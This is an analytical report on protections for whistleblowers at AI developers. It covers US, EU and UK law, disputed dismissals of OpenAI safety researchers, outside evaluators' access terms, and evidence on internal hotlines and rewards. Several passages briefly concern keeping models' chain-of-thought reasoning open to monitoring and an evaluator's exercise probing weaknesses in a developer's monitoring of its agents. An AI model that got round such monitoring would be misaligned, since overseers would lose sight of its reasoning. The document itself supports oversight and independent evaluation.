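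The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives employees and contractors immunity from trade-secret claims if they disclose a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, directly or indirectly, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This would let the engineer show her lawyer the test log and ask whether the company had broken the law. The immunity would not cover reporting a danger that she knows to be legal, and it does not by itself stop the company from dismissing her.

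No general American law protects a private-sector employee who goes to the press. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), which involved two Boeing auditors who spoke to a Seattle newspaper about the company's financial controls, the federal appeals court that covers California held that Sarbanes-Oxley protects disclosures to federal agencies, Congress and supervisors, but not to journalists. Labour law protects some employees who speak publicly about their working conditions, but the safety of a model usually isn't a working condition. The constitutional right to free speech restrains the government, not private employers.

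The American lists limit who can receive dangerous technical evidence, but they leave an employee with no protected next step if her regulator ignores her. The EU's conditions give her one. Neither approach was designed for the outsiders whom developers now invite in.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

An external evaluator is neither a colleague nor a public authority, and it may be barred from publishing most of what it learns. OpenAI's dismissal of Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni shows how much can depend on the evaluator's status.

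Before joining the company, Korbak and Balesni led a 2025 paper, with Wang among the co-authors, about models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. People can read this reasoning to see how the model reached a decision. In the summer of 2026, staff at several companies discussed plans for models that would write down fewer of these steps. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research at the time, then drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs, and Balesni posted a link to it in a company chat channel.

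By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says that he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that he gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it.

Besides campaigning as an outsider, Greenblatt had an official role at OpenAI that summer, investigating a separate matter, the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had let METR investigate the attack, and METR hired him as a contractor. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) records that he and two METR employees worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. OpenAI put Korbak on the team that worked with them. Korbak says he talked to Greenblatt on the company's messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted app.

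On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist called the reporting "confused", and within weeks the company was looking for a leaker. Its security team asked three safety researchers to unlock their personal phones and, by Balesni's account, named Greenblatt as the suspect. Some of the three had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to disappear. About a week later OpenAI called the three to separate meetings at the same time and dismissed them, on 1 October according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

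OpenAI says its investigation found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". In a statement of 9 October, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), the company referred to a significant breach of trust beyond what the three had described and denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI also said that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. A spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

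The researchers call these reasons a pretext. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes his reply that "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni believes OpenAI punished the researchers for putting safety before its near-term interests. Wang says the company cited her access to an executive's email. She had once needed that access for work and says she asked OpenAI to remove it nearly a year earlier. She reported herself after opening a sensitive message by mistake. The spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, which leaves the case against Wang unclear.

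The two sides agree on more than their public statements suggest. They agree that OpenAI had assigned Korbak to work with METR's investigators and that Signal was not an approved channel, though Korbak calls disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" throughout Silicon Valley. The three sent a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees asking the company to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring, admit outside auditors and let its researchers talk to other safety researchers. OpenAI says it agrees with these recommendations. The two sides dispute whether anyone passed on confidential information and whether OpenAI would have dismissed the three if they had been less outspoken. All three deny sharing confidential information, and Greenblatt denies being The Information's source.

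The public evidence does not show which account is true. OpenAI has a plausible reason for saying little, since a detailed accusation might reveal the secret it wants to protect and would expose former employees' private affairs. But this does not explain why it could not give the three a written account, which they say they never received. The disappearing messages are weak evidence for either side, because they may have hidden a leak or destroyed the proof that there was none. A sincere search for a leaker could also have most affected the people who dealt most with outsiders.

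OpenAI's agreement with the letter is weak evidence of its motives because, as the blogger thezvi observes, the company would have expressed support for the recommendations whether or not it meant it. He also compares the case with that of Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024 over an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner says the real reason was that he took security concerns to the board. His case is a reason to ask questions, but it is disputed.

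Balesni had worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its relationship with METR, but the relationship has continued. On 22 October, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research looked for weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents. OpenAI signed a further agreement with METR in November, but OpenAI has not published the evidence behind the dismissals. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that the company later referred to a "pattern of misconduct" without giving details, and that Wang feared employees would be too afraid to tell auditors what was going on.

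### How the law would classify a talk with an evaluator

Suppose the engineer tells a METR employee that her company skipped its tests. Under British law, the company's own procedure would determine how this disclosure is treated. If the procedure authorises her to report to METR, the Act treats the disclosure as one to her employer, and she needs only a reasonable belief that it tends to show a failing. If it doesn't, the Act puts METR in the same category as a newspaper. A tribunal would probably be more sympathetic than if she had told a journalist, because it must consider who received the disclosure, but she would still have to meet the extra conditions.

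The EU directive protects internal reports, external reports and public disclosures, but an engineer's private conversation with an evaluator is none of these. The company could close this gap by appointing the evaluator to run its internal reporting channel, which the directive allows an outside party to do. If the AI Office had appointed the evaluator as one of its independent experts, as the AI Act allows, the engineer could argue that she was reporting to an authority.

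The Strasbourg criteria apply more easily to the conversation because they do not depend on a label. METR might count as another competent body that an employee should approach before going public, and telling a few people who are bound to confidentiality does less damage than publishing the information. But she could make this argument only after losing her job, and only in a country that has signed the Convention.

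An employee who takes a concern to a non-profit evaluator such as METR would have little protection in California, because neither SB 53 nor the older section of the Labor Code lists such evaluators among the recipients of protected reports. If a federal agency were testing the model instead, telling the agency the same thing could count as a report to an authority. Sarbanes-Oxley covers reports to people "working for the employer" who have authority to investigate misconduct, so an employee reporting shareholder fraud might argue that a hired investigator qualifies. An evaluator who only measures a model's abilities probably would not. The immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act might cover trade secrets that an employee gives METR in confidence to pass to an official, because the Act allows indirect disclosure, but she would be unwise to rely on this.

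The three researchers do not claim that they went to METR to report wrongdoing. If OpenAI dismissed them simply for speaking too much to safety organisations, California's whistleblower statutes might not forbid it. Proving that the stated reason was a pretext would help them only if the real reason was unlawful. They would have a better argument if they could show that OpenAI dismissed them for their internal warnings about opaque models, and that those warnings concerned a breach of law or a catastrophic risk that SB 53 covers.

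### What Anthropic and OpenAI offered METR

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October, two weeks after the dismissals. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) promised evaluators "employee-like access" and said they could see evidence too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish. Anthropic also wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does, which they can hardly do unless staff talk to them.

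Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* lists the exceptions as customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, and METR may publicly question those redactions without revealing the redacted material. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers need approval to publish anything.

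Anthropic also encourages staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. An Anthropic engineer can therefore discuss missing tests with METR much more confidently than an OpenAI engineer could have in September. She would have to be careful when warning that a new design hides a model's reasoning, the subject that preceded the trouble at OpenAI, because it may be impossible to explain the problem without describing the model's architecture.

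Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking, where supervisors place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. American law forbids insured banks to punish employees for telling federal banking agencies about possible violations of law or substantial dangers to the public. No comparable law protects a person who speaks to a METR employee, even if her position resembles a bank inspector's.

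An evaluator may also learn much more than it can publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that the details could show other developers how to go faster, and that this assessment was separate from the new embedded evaluators. His reason is serious, but the public must still take METR's conclusions largely on trust.

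OpenAI's terms for outside evaluators have become looser over the year. METR (2026) tested its GPT-5.6 Sol model in June under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. It offered them some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff, depending on what each assessment needs. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the choice of partners but judged that the access offered fell short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had pledged in September.

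Apollo published its conditions in more detail. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

This rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but it also gives the company some control over what staff can tell the public through Apollo. If the engineer tells Apollo that nobody ran the tests, Apollo should ask for the log instead of relying on her word. That would also protect her, because asking OpenAI to confirm her remark might reveal that she made it.

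### What written rules would settle

The three researchers asked OpenAI to explain how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". A short document could answer most of the questions their case raised. It should list the people at each evaluator whom staff may talk to and the subjects they may discuss with each person, because permission to discuss an incident with Greenblatt did not necessarily cover model design. It should also say which messaging apps staff may use, how long they must keep the messages, and who can quickly tell them whether a detail is secret.

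Such rules would protect the company too. If OpenAI had required Korbak to use a channel that kept a record, it could now check what he wrote instead of wondering what had disappeared. If an employee had written approval before sending a document, neither side would have to reconstruct a conversation. The company should first respond to an honest mistake with a correction. If it dismisses someone, it should give written reasons that identify the rule and the conduct, and it can require the employee to keep them confidential if necessary.

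The fear that secrets will leak through evaluators is reasonable, because one evaluator, METR, works with both OpenAI and Anthropic. METR uses codenames for unreleased models, even in conversations where everyone knows the developer, and keeps separate copies of its code that only the people working on an evaluation can open (METR, 2026). It also disclosed two security incidents in 2026, though it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. A developer could reasonably keep the details of its architecture from most evaluators while letting staff tell them that a design makes a model harder to monitor.

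Rules that require a manager's permission for every conversation would defeat one purpose of inviting outside evaluators. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that outside assessments help to "protect against blind spots", but a manager is unlikely to send an evaluator to an employee who thinks the manager has missed something. According to Reuters, METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. The company could approve the evaluator and the topics in advance, then let METR choose whom to interview and keep what each person said confidential from management.

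The rules should also cover an employee who reveals wrongdoing during such an interview. The company could promise to treat what she says as an internal report, with the same ban on retaliation. In Britain, if a written procedure said this, her disclosure would only have to meet the Act's easiest test. The evaluator would need to tell her beforehand whether it will pass on what she says, to whom, and whether it can withhold her name. Otherwise she might think she had reported the missing tests when she had only answered a researcher's question.

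## Do internal channels and protections against retaliation work?

Written rules help an employee only if the company follows them. It is hard to tell whether companies do, because successful internal reports rarely become public. If an engineer reports missing tests and her manager runs them, nobody outside the team needs to hear about it. Researchers have instead studied famous whistleblowers, hotline records, fraud cases and staff surveys. Each of these sources leaves some people out, and nearly all the evidence comes from industries other than AI.

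### Thirty well-known cases

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers 30 people drawn at random from two lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one by the Government Accountability Project, an American advocacy group. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy. Beri and Baker typically spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, reading interviews and press reports to fill in 58 fields. They give a range where the sources were incomplete, so their finding that 57–67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation means that 17 of the 30 did and three more may have.

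Half of the 30 whistleblowers first reported to someone inside their organisation, and at least 83% made their last report to someone outside it. Harassment and unjust dismissal were the most common forms of retaliation, and at least four people received death threats. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of 43–57% of the group and helped the careers of 17–30%.

These figures cannot show how often internal reports succeed because, as Beri and Baker acknowledge, their sample contains only people whose disclosures had an effect, and it favours famous people. Suppose 1,000 employees report problems internally and their employers fix 900 of the problems. Of the other 100 employees, ten go to the press and become well known. A researcher who studies only those ten will find that internal reporting failed every time, although it worked 90% of the time. The real success rate could also be much lower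 than in this example, because the sample leaves out everyone who gave up after a manager ignored them.

### Two million internal reports

Companies' own records include cases that never became public. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports made to more than 1,000 listed American companies. They got the data from NAVEX, whose reporting tool Anthropic was using in December 2025. Companies with more reports later had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits.

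*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), a summary of an earlier version of the study, quantifies this link. A one-standard-deviation increase in use of the internal reporting system, which is a substantial difference between companies, was associated with 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits in the following year and 8.9% less paid in settlements. Over three years, the differences were 6.9% and 20.4%. Companies that actively used their internal systems also did not have more reports to regulators.

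The two professors think that reports let managers deal with problems before anyone sues. However, well-run companies may both encourage reports and get into less trouble for other reasons. In the 2018 version, the companies that used their systems most were more profitable, and those with weak governance tended to use theirs less. The professors controlled for related differences between companies, but good management could still explain the results.

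Most of the reports also had little to do with the dangers that worry AI staff. About 55% concerned personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination, 8% workplace safety, and under 1% accounting, the subject for which Congress had required the hotlines. Lawsuits would be a poor measure of success at a frontier developer, because a channel that stopped one catastrophic release in ten years would barely change the number of lawsuits. The study's most useful lesson for a developer is that few reports may mean a neglected channel, so a year without a safety report is not evidence that the models are safe.

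### Testing the hotlines

A hotline can fail before anyone reads the report. For *Paper Versus Practice* (2020), Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School made four inquiries to each of nearly 250 companies, about suspected accounting manipulation, bribery, harassment and discrimination. A fifth of the companies had an obstacle such as a disconnected phone line, a bounced email or a link to the wrong website. About 90% responded in time, which suggests that most companies do not ignore their hotlines.

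A company may reply promptly to a report and still not investigate it. *The Difficulty of Being Good* (2018), an earlier version of Soltes's paper, quotes a manager at ADT, a security company whose hotline received more than 100 allegations of fraud a year. Before 2014, nobody investigated them adequately. At least seven calls over two years could have helped the company discover a theft that cost it more than $100,000. The manager thought that investigating the first call properly might have kept the loss to $7,000.

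Soltes also found that 13% of companies explicitly discouraged anonymous reports. Companies with signs of weak financial controls or more recent regulatory violations were more likely to do so, although they may have needed the reports most. Anonymous reporters can have trouble even at companies that welcome their reports. University of New Hampshire's *Anonymous Whistle-Blowing Systems Are Often Dysfunctional, New Research Finds* (2010) describes an experiment in which 83 experienced audit committee members assessed an allegation against executives and decided how much to spend investigating it. The researchers concluded that such directors can fail to investigate anonymous allegations sufficiently.

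More than 90% of the companies in Soltes's test had hired an outside firm to run their hotline. But in an experiment reported in *An Examination of the Effects of Procedural Safeguards* (2009), people were more willing to report fraud to a hotline that the company ran itself. The participants only said what they would do, and employees who distrust their executives might choose differently. A developer should ask its own staff before assuming that an outside supplier will make them more willing to report.

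Soltes suggests that investigators phone a company's hotline before they give it credit for having one. A regulator, or an external evaluator with the board's permission, could test an AI company the same way. The tester could report a fictional missed safety test and record who replied and how quickly. To find out whether anyone would investigate, the tester would also need to see whether the recipient asked for the test log.

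### How often do people suffer for reporting?

Estimates of how many reporters suffer retaliation range from 22% to 82%, mostly because researchers have counted different people. The highest figure comes from *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009), a study of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 that had all led to shareholder lawsuits. The researchers read about 800 news articles per case to work out who first exposed the fraud. Employees did so in 17% of cases, auditors in 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 7%.

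Among the employees whose names became known, 82% alleged that they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed. Many others had withheld their names, and the paper's percentages imply that the named group contained only about 20 people. All of them had exposed frauds large enough to cause a public scandal.

A survey of ordinary workers found a much lower rate of retaliation. CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, summarises the 2011 National Business Ethics Survey, in which 45% of American workers had observed wrongdoing and 65% of those had reported it. Of those who reported, 22% said they had experienced retaliation, while 46% of those who kept quiet cited fear of it. At those rates, about 64 of every 1,000 workers reported wrongdoing and said they experienced retaliation. About 72 more saw wrongdoing but kept quiet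 at least partly out of fear, and a company that counted only complaints of retaliation would miss them.

An AI researcher who reports that executives broke a public safety promise probably faces a higher risk than the survey's average reporter, because she threatens more powerful people. Her risk may still be lower than that of the reporters in the fraud cases if she reports early and the company fixes the problem. Both sources rely on reporters' own accounts, and some may have blamed their report for a dismissal that had other causes.

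The fraud cases also provide a rough test of legal protection. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the protection Sarbanes-Oxley gave employees in 2002 had an effect. By contrast, the share of frauds that auditors exposed rose from 6% to 24% after rules gave them more responsibility. The data end only two years after the law passed and include few employees, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Still, it gives legislators no reason to assume that a ban on retaliation will by itself lead people to speak up.

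The evidence from AI companies is thinner. AIWI does not say how many AI company insiders answered its anonymous survey or how it recruited them, so we cannot tell from the answers how common any view is. Some respondents suspected that a report would achieve nothing or be a trap. One expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Such consequences might include a dull project or a smaller bonus.

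It may be impossible to prove that an employee was given a dull project as punishment for reporting a concern, but a pattern across many whistleblowers would be easier to detect. AIWI wants companies to publish figures such as the percentage of whistleblowers who later leave. If, for example, 30% of the people who filed safety reports left within a year, compared with 12% of similar colleagues, the company would need to explain the difference. For small teams, where published figures could identify individuals, an outside auditor could check the figures privately.

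### Proving why someone lost her job

Suppose the engineer reports the missing safety tests in May, misses a deadline in June and loses her job in July, when the company cuts her team. Her manager may have resented the report, been unhappy about the missed deadline and needed to save money, and he may not know which reason mattered most. To show why she was dismissed, she needs his messages about her, the list of people he considered dismissing, and the records of colleagues who missed deadlines and kept their jobs. The company holds most of the evidence.

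American whistleblower laws help by dividing the burden of proof. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, an employee must show four things:

1. She made a report that the law protects.
2. Her employer knew or suspected that she had made it.
3. Her employer took action against her.
4. Her report was a "contributing factor" in that action.

She only has to show that each of these is more likely than not, and her report does not have to be the main reason. If she does, the employer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have done the same without the report. The engineer might meet the fourth requirement with an email in which her manager called the report disloyal. The company might still win if it showed that it had dismissed everyone on the team who missed the June deadline.

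In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court settled whether a whistleblower must prove "retaliatory intent" under this test. Trevor Murray wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for the bank UBS and had to certify that it reflected his own views. He told his supervisor that traders were pressing him to skew it. UBS dismissed him in February 2012 and said that it was cutting costs. A jury found for Murray, but an appeals court set the verdict aside because the judge had not told jurors that Murray had to prove retaliatory intent.

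The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement. An employee has to show that the report contributed to the decision, but not that her employer meant to punish her. The court gave the example of an employer that moves a whistleblower because it thinks he might be happier in a job without reporting duties. A manager at an AI company might similarly believe, in all sincerity, that a worried researcher would be more comfortable away from the next release.

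After Murray's victory, the appeals court ordered a new trial in February 2025 because the judge had told jurors that a contributing factor was anything that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to dismiss him. The appeals court thought this standard was too low. The order left Murray without a final award thirteen years after his dismissal.

California divides the burden in much the same way, both in its older Labor Code protections and in SB 53. The EU's directive goes further, because once an employee shows that she made a protected report and then suffered harm, the court presumes retaliation and the employer must prove that it had proper grounds. British law protects a dismissed employee only if the report was the sole or main reason for the dismissal. The engineer with three plausible causes for her dismissal would therefore have her best chance in the EU and her worst in Britain.

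### Two disputed dismissals at OpenAI

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on the OpenAI team that studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. In 2023 he wrote a memo arguing that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its most important secrets. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that he had sent the memo to some board members after a security incident, and that the company had formally warned him for doing so.

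OpenAI fired him in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. He says the supposed leak was a document about preparing for advanced AI, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comments after removing anything sensitive. He also says that sharing such documents was normal at the company, and that OpenAI told him the security memo was a major reason it fired him instead of giving him another warning. An OpenAI spokeswoman told The New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure, and that the company disagreed with how he had described its security.

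OpenAI could have dismissed Aschenbrenner both for the memo and for giving outsiders a document, which he agrees he did. If he could prove what he says OpenAI told him about the memo, he would have strong evidence that it was a contributing factor. OpenAI would then need to show that it would have dismissed him for sharing the document even if he had never written to the board.

Even that might not have won him a case, because the burden of proof shifts only if the law protects the report. In 2024, a memo about weak security did not necessarily describe a violation of any law. If Congress passed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, an employee who wrote a similar memo would have a much better claim under the bill's category for security lapses.

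In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive and vice-president whose team wrote the rules for using its products. Mint's *OpenAI executive who opposed ‘adult mode’ fired for sexual discrimination* reprints The Wall Street Journal's account. Beiermeister had told colleagues that she opposed a planned feature for generating erotica in ChatGPT. She also believed that OpenAI's measures against child exploitation material were not effective enough and that the company could not adequately keep adult content away from teenagers.

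The company dismissed Beiermeister after she took a leave of absence. It alleged that she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false". A company spokeswoman praised her contributions and denied that her dismissal was linked to the issues she had raised.

The timing gives outsiders a reason to suspect retaliation. But several other employees and members of OpenAI's advisory council on well-being had also expressed concerns about the feature. If those employees kept their jobs, OpenAI could argue that it tolerated such objections, though a vice-president's may be harder to ignore. It would help to know when the male colleague complained, who decided to dismiss her, and how the company had treated other executives accused of similar conduct. OpenAI has a good reason not to publish a personnel file, so the public may never find out.

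Like Aschenbrenner and the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, Beiermeister would also have to show that the law protected what she said. Telling colleagues that a lawful product is a bad idea is not usually a protected report. Her warning about child exploitation material is more likely to qualify, if she told a suitable recipient and reasonably believed the company was breaking a law.

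### Arbitration and remedies

A court can order an employer to hand over the messages and personnel records that a dismissed employee needs as evidence. But many American employees agree, when they join a company, to take any dispute to private arbitration instead. An arbitrator can also demand documents but often allows fewer requests, and the losing side has little chance to appeal. Because the hearings are private, an employee may never learn that colleagues have won similar cases.

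Sarbanes-Oxley makes agreements that commit employees to arbitration before a dispute arises unenforceable for claims under its whistleblower section. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the federal AI proposals also bar such agreements. California has less freedom to do this because the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 generally requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements. A claim under SB 53 could therefore be heard in private arbitration, which gives even Californian staff, who already have some protection, a reason to want a federal law.

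An employee who wins under Sarbanes-Oxley can get her job back, along with her lost pay, interest and legal costs. Grassley's bill would double the award for lost pay. For many AI staff, though, the largest loss is unvested equity, and a court may struggle to decide what shares in a private company would have been worth. Few people would want to return to a manager they had accused. An award that arrives years later doesn't help colleagues who are deciding now whether to report a danger. SB 53 partly addresses the delay by letting a covered employee ask for a temporary court order while the case continues.

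Beri and Baker suggest that authorities could enforce the ban on retaliation proactively. For example, an inspector could check what has happened to each whistleblower after six months and after a year. This would also help employees who cannot afford a lawyer or whose punishment is too small to justify a lawsuit.

### Would rewards bring better reports?

Legal protection can at best restore what a whistleblower has lost, while a reward can leave her better off. The United States already rewards people who report some kinds of fraud. Under the False Claims Act, someone who exposes fraud against the government can receive 15–30% of the money it recovers. The SEC pays 10–30% of the penalties that result from a successful tip.

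The best evidence that rewards work comes from healthcare, where the False Claims Act often applies because the government pays many of the bills. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of frauds in healthcare but 14% in other industries. The difference remained after they controlled for other industry characteristics. Successful claimants in their sample received an average of $46.7 million. Beri and Baker also cite a review of laboratory experiments that found rewards make people more likely to report.

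Employers fear that rewards will attract weak or dishonest claims. In the 2007 version of their paper, Dyck and colleagues found that rewards helped reveal frauds against the government without increasing frivolous lawsuits. But a lawsuit takes far more effort than a tip. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in the 2024 financial year and paid rewards to 47 people. Critics say it has only 30 to 50 staff to sift the tips, which would be 500 to 830 tips per person.

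Beri and Baker reply that useless tips do little harm to compliance as long as regulators do not act on them. A company has less reason to behave well if it expects a fine either way, but tips that regulators discard do not affect its incentives. They are right about incentives, but they understate the burden on the regulator. Few people can judge whether a technical account of a model's behaviour shows a real danger, and the time they spend on bad tips delays their review of good ones.

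A second objection is that employees will skip the internal channel and take a valuable tip straight to the government. Stubben and Welch offer some support for this, finding that accounting reports made up a smaller share of internal reports after 2010, when Congress created the SEC's whistleblower awards. But the share could also have fallen because other kinds of report increased. AIWI cites the SEC's 2021 report, which found that three-quarters of award recipients had first raised the matter inside their organisations. That figure leaves out people whose employers fixed the problem, so it doesn't measure how many employees bypassed a channel that would have worked.

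The law can reduce this risk without requiring anyone to report internally first. If an employee reports internally and then contacts the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats her tip as if it had arrived on the day of the internal report. She can therefore give her company a chance to respond without losing her place to someone who went to the SEC sooner. The SEC can also pay more to people who used the internal channel. An AI whistleblower programme could copy both rules, with a shorter period for urgent dangers.

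Rewards might also weaken moral motives. In Beri and Baker's 30 cases, at least 87% of the whistleblowers seemed to act partly for moral reasons, and money could have been the only motive in just one case. But we can't infer much about rewards from these cases, since only four people used procedures that could have paid them. Experiments on whether rewards weaken moral motives have had conflicting results.

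For AI, low penalties may be a greater obstacle to rewards than motives are. SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million, so a 30% reward would be at most $300,000, far less than the equity Kokotajlo risked. Beri and Baker would raise both the penalties and the percentage, although the reward must stay below the fine. Otherwise, an employee and a company could arrange a violation, pay the fine and share the profit.

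Paying whistleblowers a percentage of the fine also rewards them for waiting. An employee who reports the first test her company skips may earn less than one who waits until it has skipped ten. Someone who reports a danger that breaks no law gets nothing, because there is no fine. A fixed payment for early reports that investigators confirm would avoid both problems, although somebody would have to fund it. Auditors and other staff whose job is to find violations might reasonably receive less, because their employer already pays them to look.

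### An office for AI whistleblowers

Beri and Baker propose a single office for the whole industry that would receive and investigate tips, pay rewards and protect the people who report. It would accept anonymous tips online or through a lawyer. They suggest it could also handle reports about smuggled AI chips and, in an international version, about countries that secretly break an agreement on AI. They recommend a type of American visa, meant for people who help with investigations, for informants in other countries.

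A specialised office could employ people who understand both AI and whistleblower law, and AI company employees would know where to report concerns. But it would need rules to enforce. If Congress didn't give it the power to demand a company's records, the office could confirm that an engineer's concern was serious but do little about it. Its effectiveness would also depend on its budget, as the SEC's backlog shows. Beri and Baker recommend adequate staffing because people will stop sending tips if nobody reads them.

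They also want the office to advise people who are unsure whether they have reasonable cause to report. Such advice is more valuable because the decision is stressful. In a study they cite, half of 26 pharmaceutical industry whistleblowers had stress-related health problems such as insomnia and panic attacks. However, an employee might hesitate to ask the office a question if its investigators could treat it as a tip. It would be better to fund separate advisers who owe her confidentiality and have no part in deciding whether her report succeeds.

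An adviser could tell the engineer which law covers the missing tests and what she may safely show to whom. The adviser could also tell her to report in writing, note the date and recipient, and not take documents she has no right to remove. She needs this advice before she speaks to her manager, because if she only raises the problem in conversation, she may later be unable to prove that she reported it.

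## Where does the comparison with whistleblowing in a democratic state fail?

Philosophers developed their theories of disclosure for government officials, and some explicitly exclude companies. Kumar and Santoro set aside professional misconduct, including corruption in private firms, and defend only what they call political whistleblowing. Boot considers only the unauthorised publication of classified government documents. The discussion so far has assumed that the secrets of the engineer's company deserve the same respect as a state's. But the company differs from a state in at least six ways, some of which make her disclosure easier to justify and some harder.

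### Managers have no mandate

An elected government keeps secrets using power that citizens have given it, but nobody elected the executives of an AI company. If the head of research decides to say nothing about the missing tests, the engineer who reveals them is not claiming more say than other citizens over a decision they made together. Her disclosure is therefore easier to justify than Snowden's, because it does not face the democratic-authority objection. Abiri (2026) goes further in *Corporations Constitute Intelligence*, arguing that no democratic body has the authority to determine the principles that govern how AI behaves.

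The company still has claims on her. She signed a contract, which can carry weight without a democratic vote, and Kumar and Santoro mention a duty of loyalty to colleagues, who may not approve of what she does. But the weight of a promise depends partly on its content, as Delmas's gangster example shows. A confidentiality agreement therefore carries much more weight when it protects customers' data than when the company uses it to hide a skipped test. The owners also have a claim because they paid for the research, but this gives them a say over their property, not over risks to other people. For example, a restaurant owner may keep his recipes secret but may not hide the fact that his kitchen is making customers ill.

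A defender of the company could also raise the democratic-authority objection if Congress had debated a bill to make the tests compulsory and voted it down. An employee who then used secret documents to shame her company into running the tests would be trying to impose a rule that the people's representatives had rejected. The strength of this objection depends largely on what Congress decided. If it never voted, it made no decision, like the legislature in Boot's war example. If it voted without knowing that companies skip tests they have promised, it cannot have accepted the practice. Even a clear vote against compulsory tests would not be a vote to stop citizens from learning whether companies run voluntary ones.

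Companies also influence what legislatures leave unregulated. Late in 2026, Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, criticised Anthropic for quietly circulating a draft federal bill that would have barred states from requiring developers to publish safety plans, obtain independent evaluations or report incidents. Anthropic said it would rewrite the language that overrides state law. Companies may lobby like anyone else, but they can hardly cite a lack of rules they lobbied for as the public's decision about what they may keep secret.

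New York's elected attorney general, Letitia James, has invited workers to confidentially report unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies through her office's secure portal, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*. An employee who does so is not overriding a democratic authority, and a manager who tells her to keep quiet comes closer to overriding one.

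Sagar's worry about partial knowledge also applies to companies, because the engineer's managers may know something about the tests that she does not. Estlund's reason for deferring to them is weaker, because he has in mind a process designed to find out whether a policy is just, while a company's release process mostly determines whether a product is ready to sell. The company therefore cannot ask her to use its channel first merely because it is in charge. It has to offer a channel that establishes facts reliably, and it should let her approach a public authority at any stage, since officials there have a mandate that her managers lack.

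### Free speech at work

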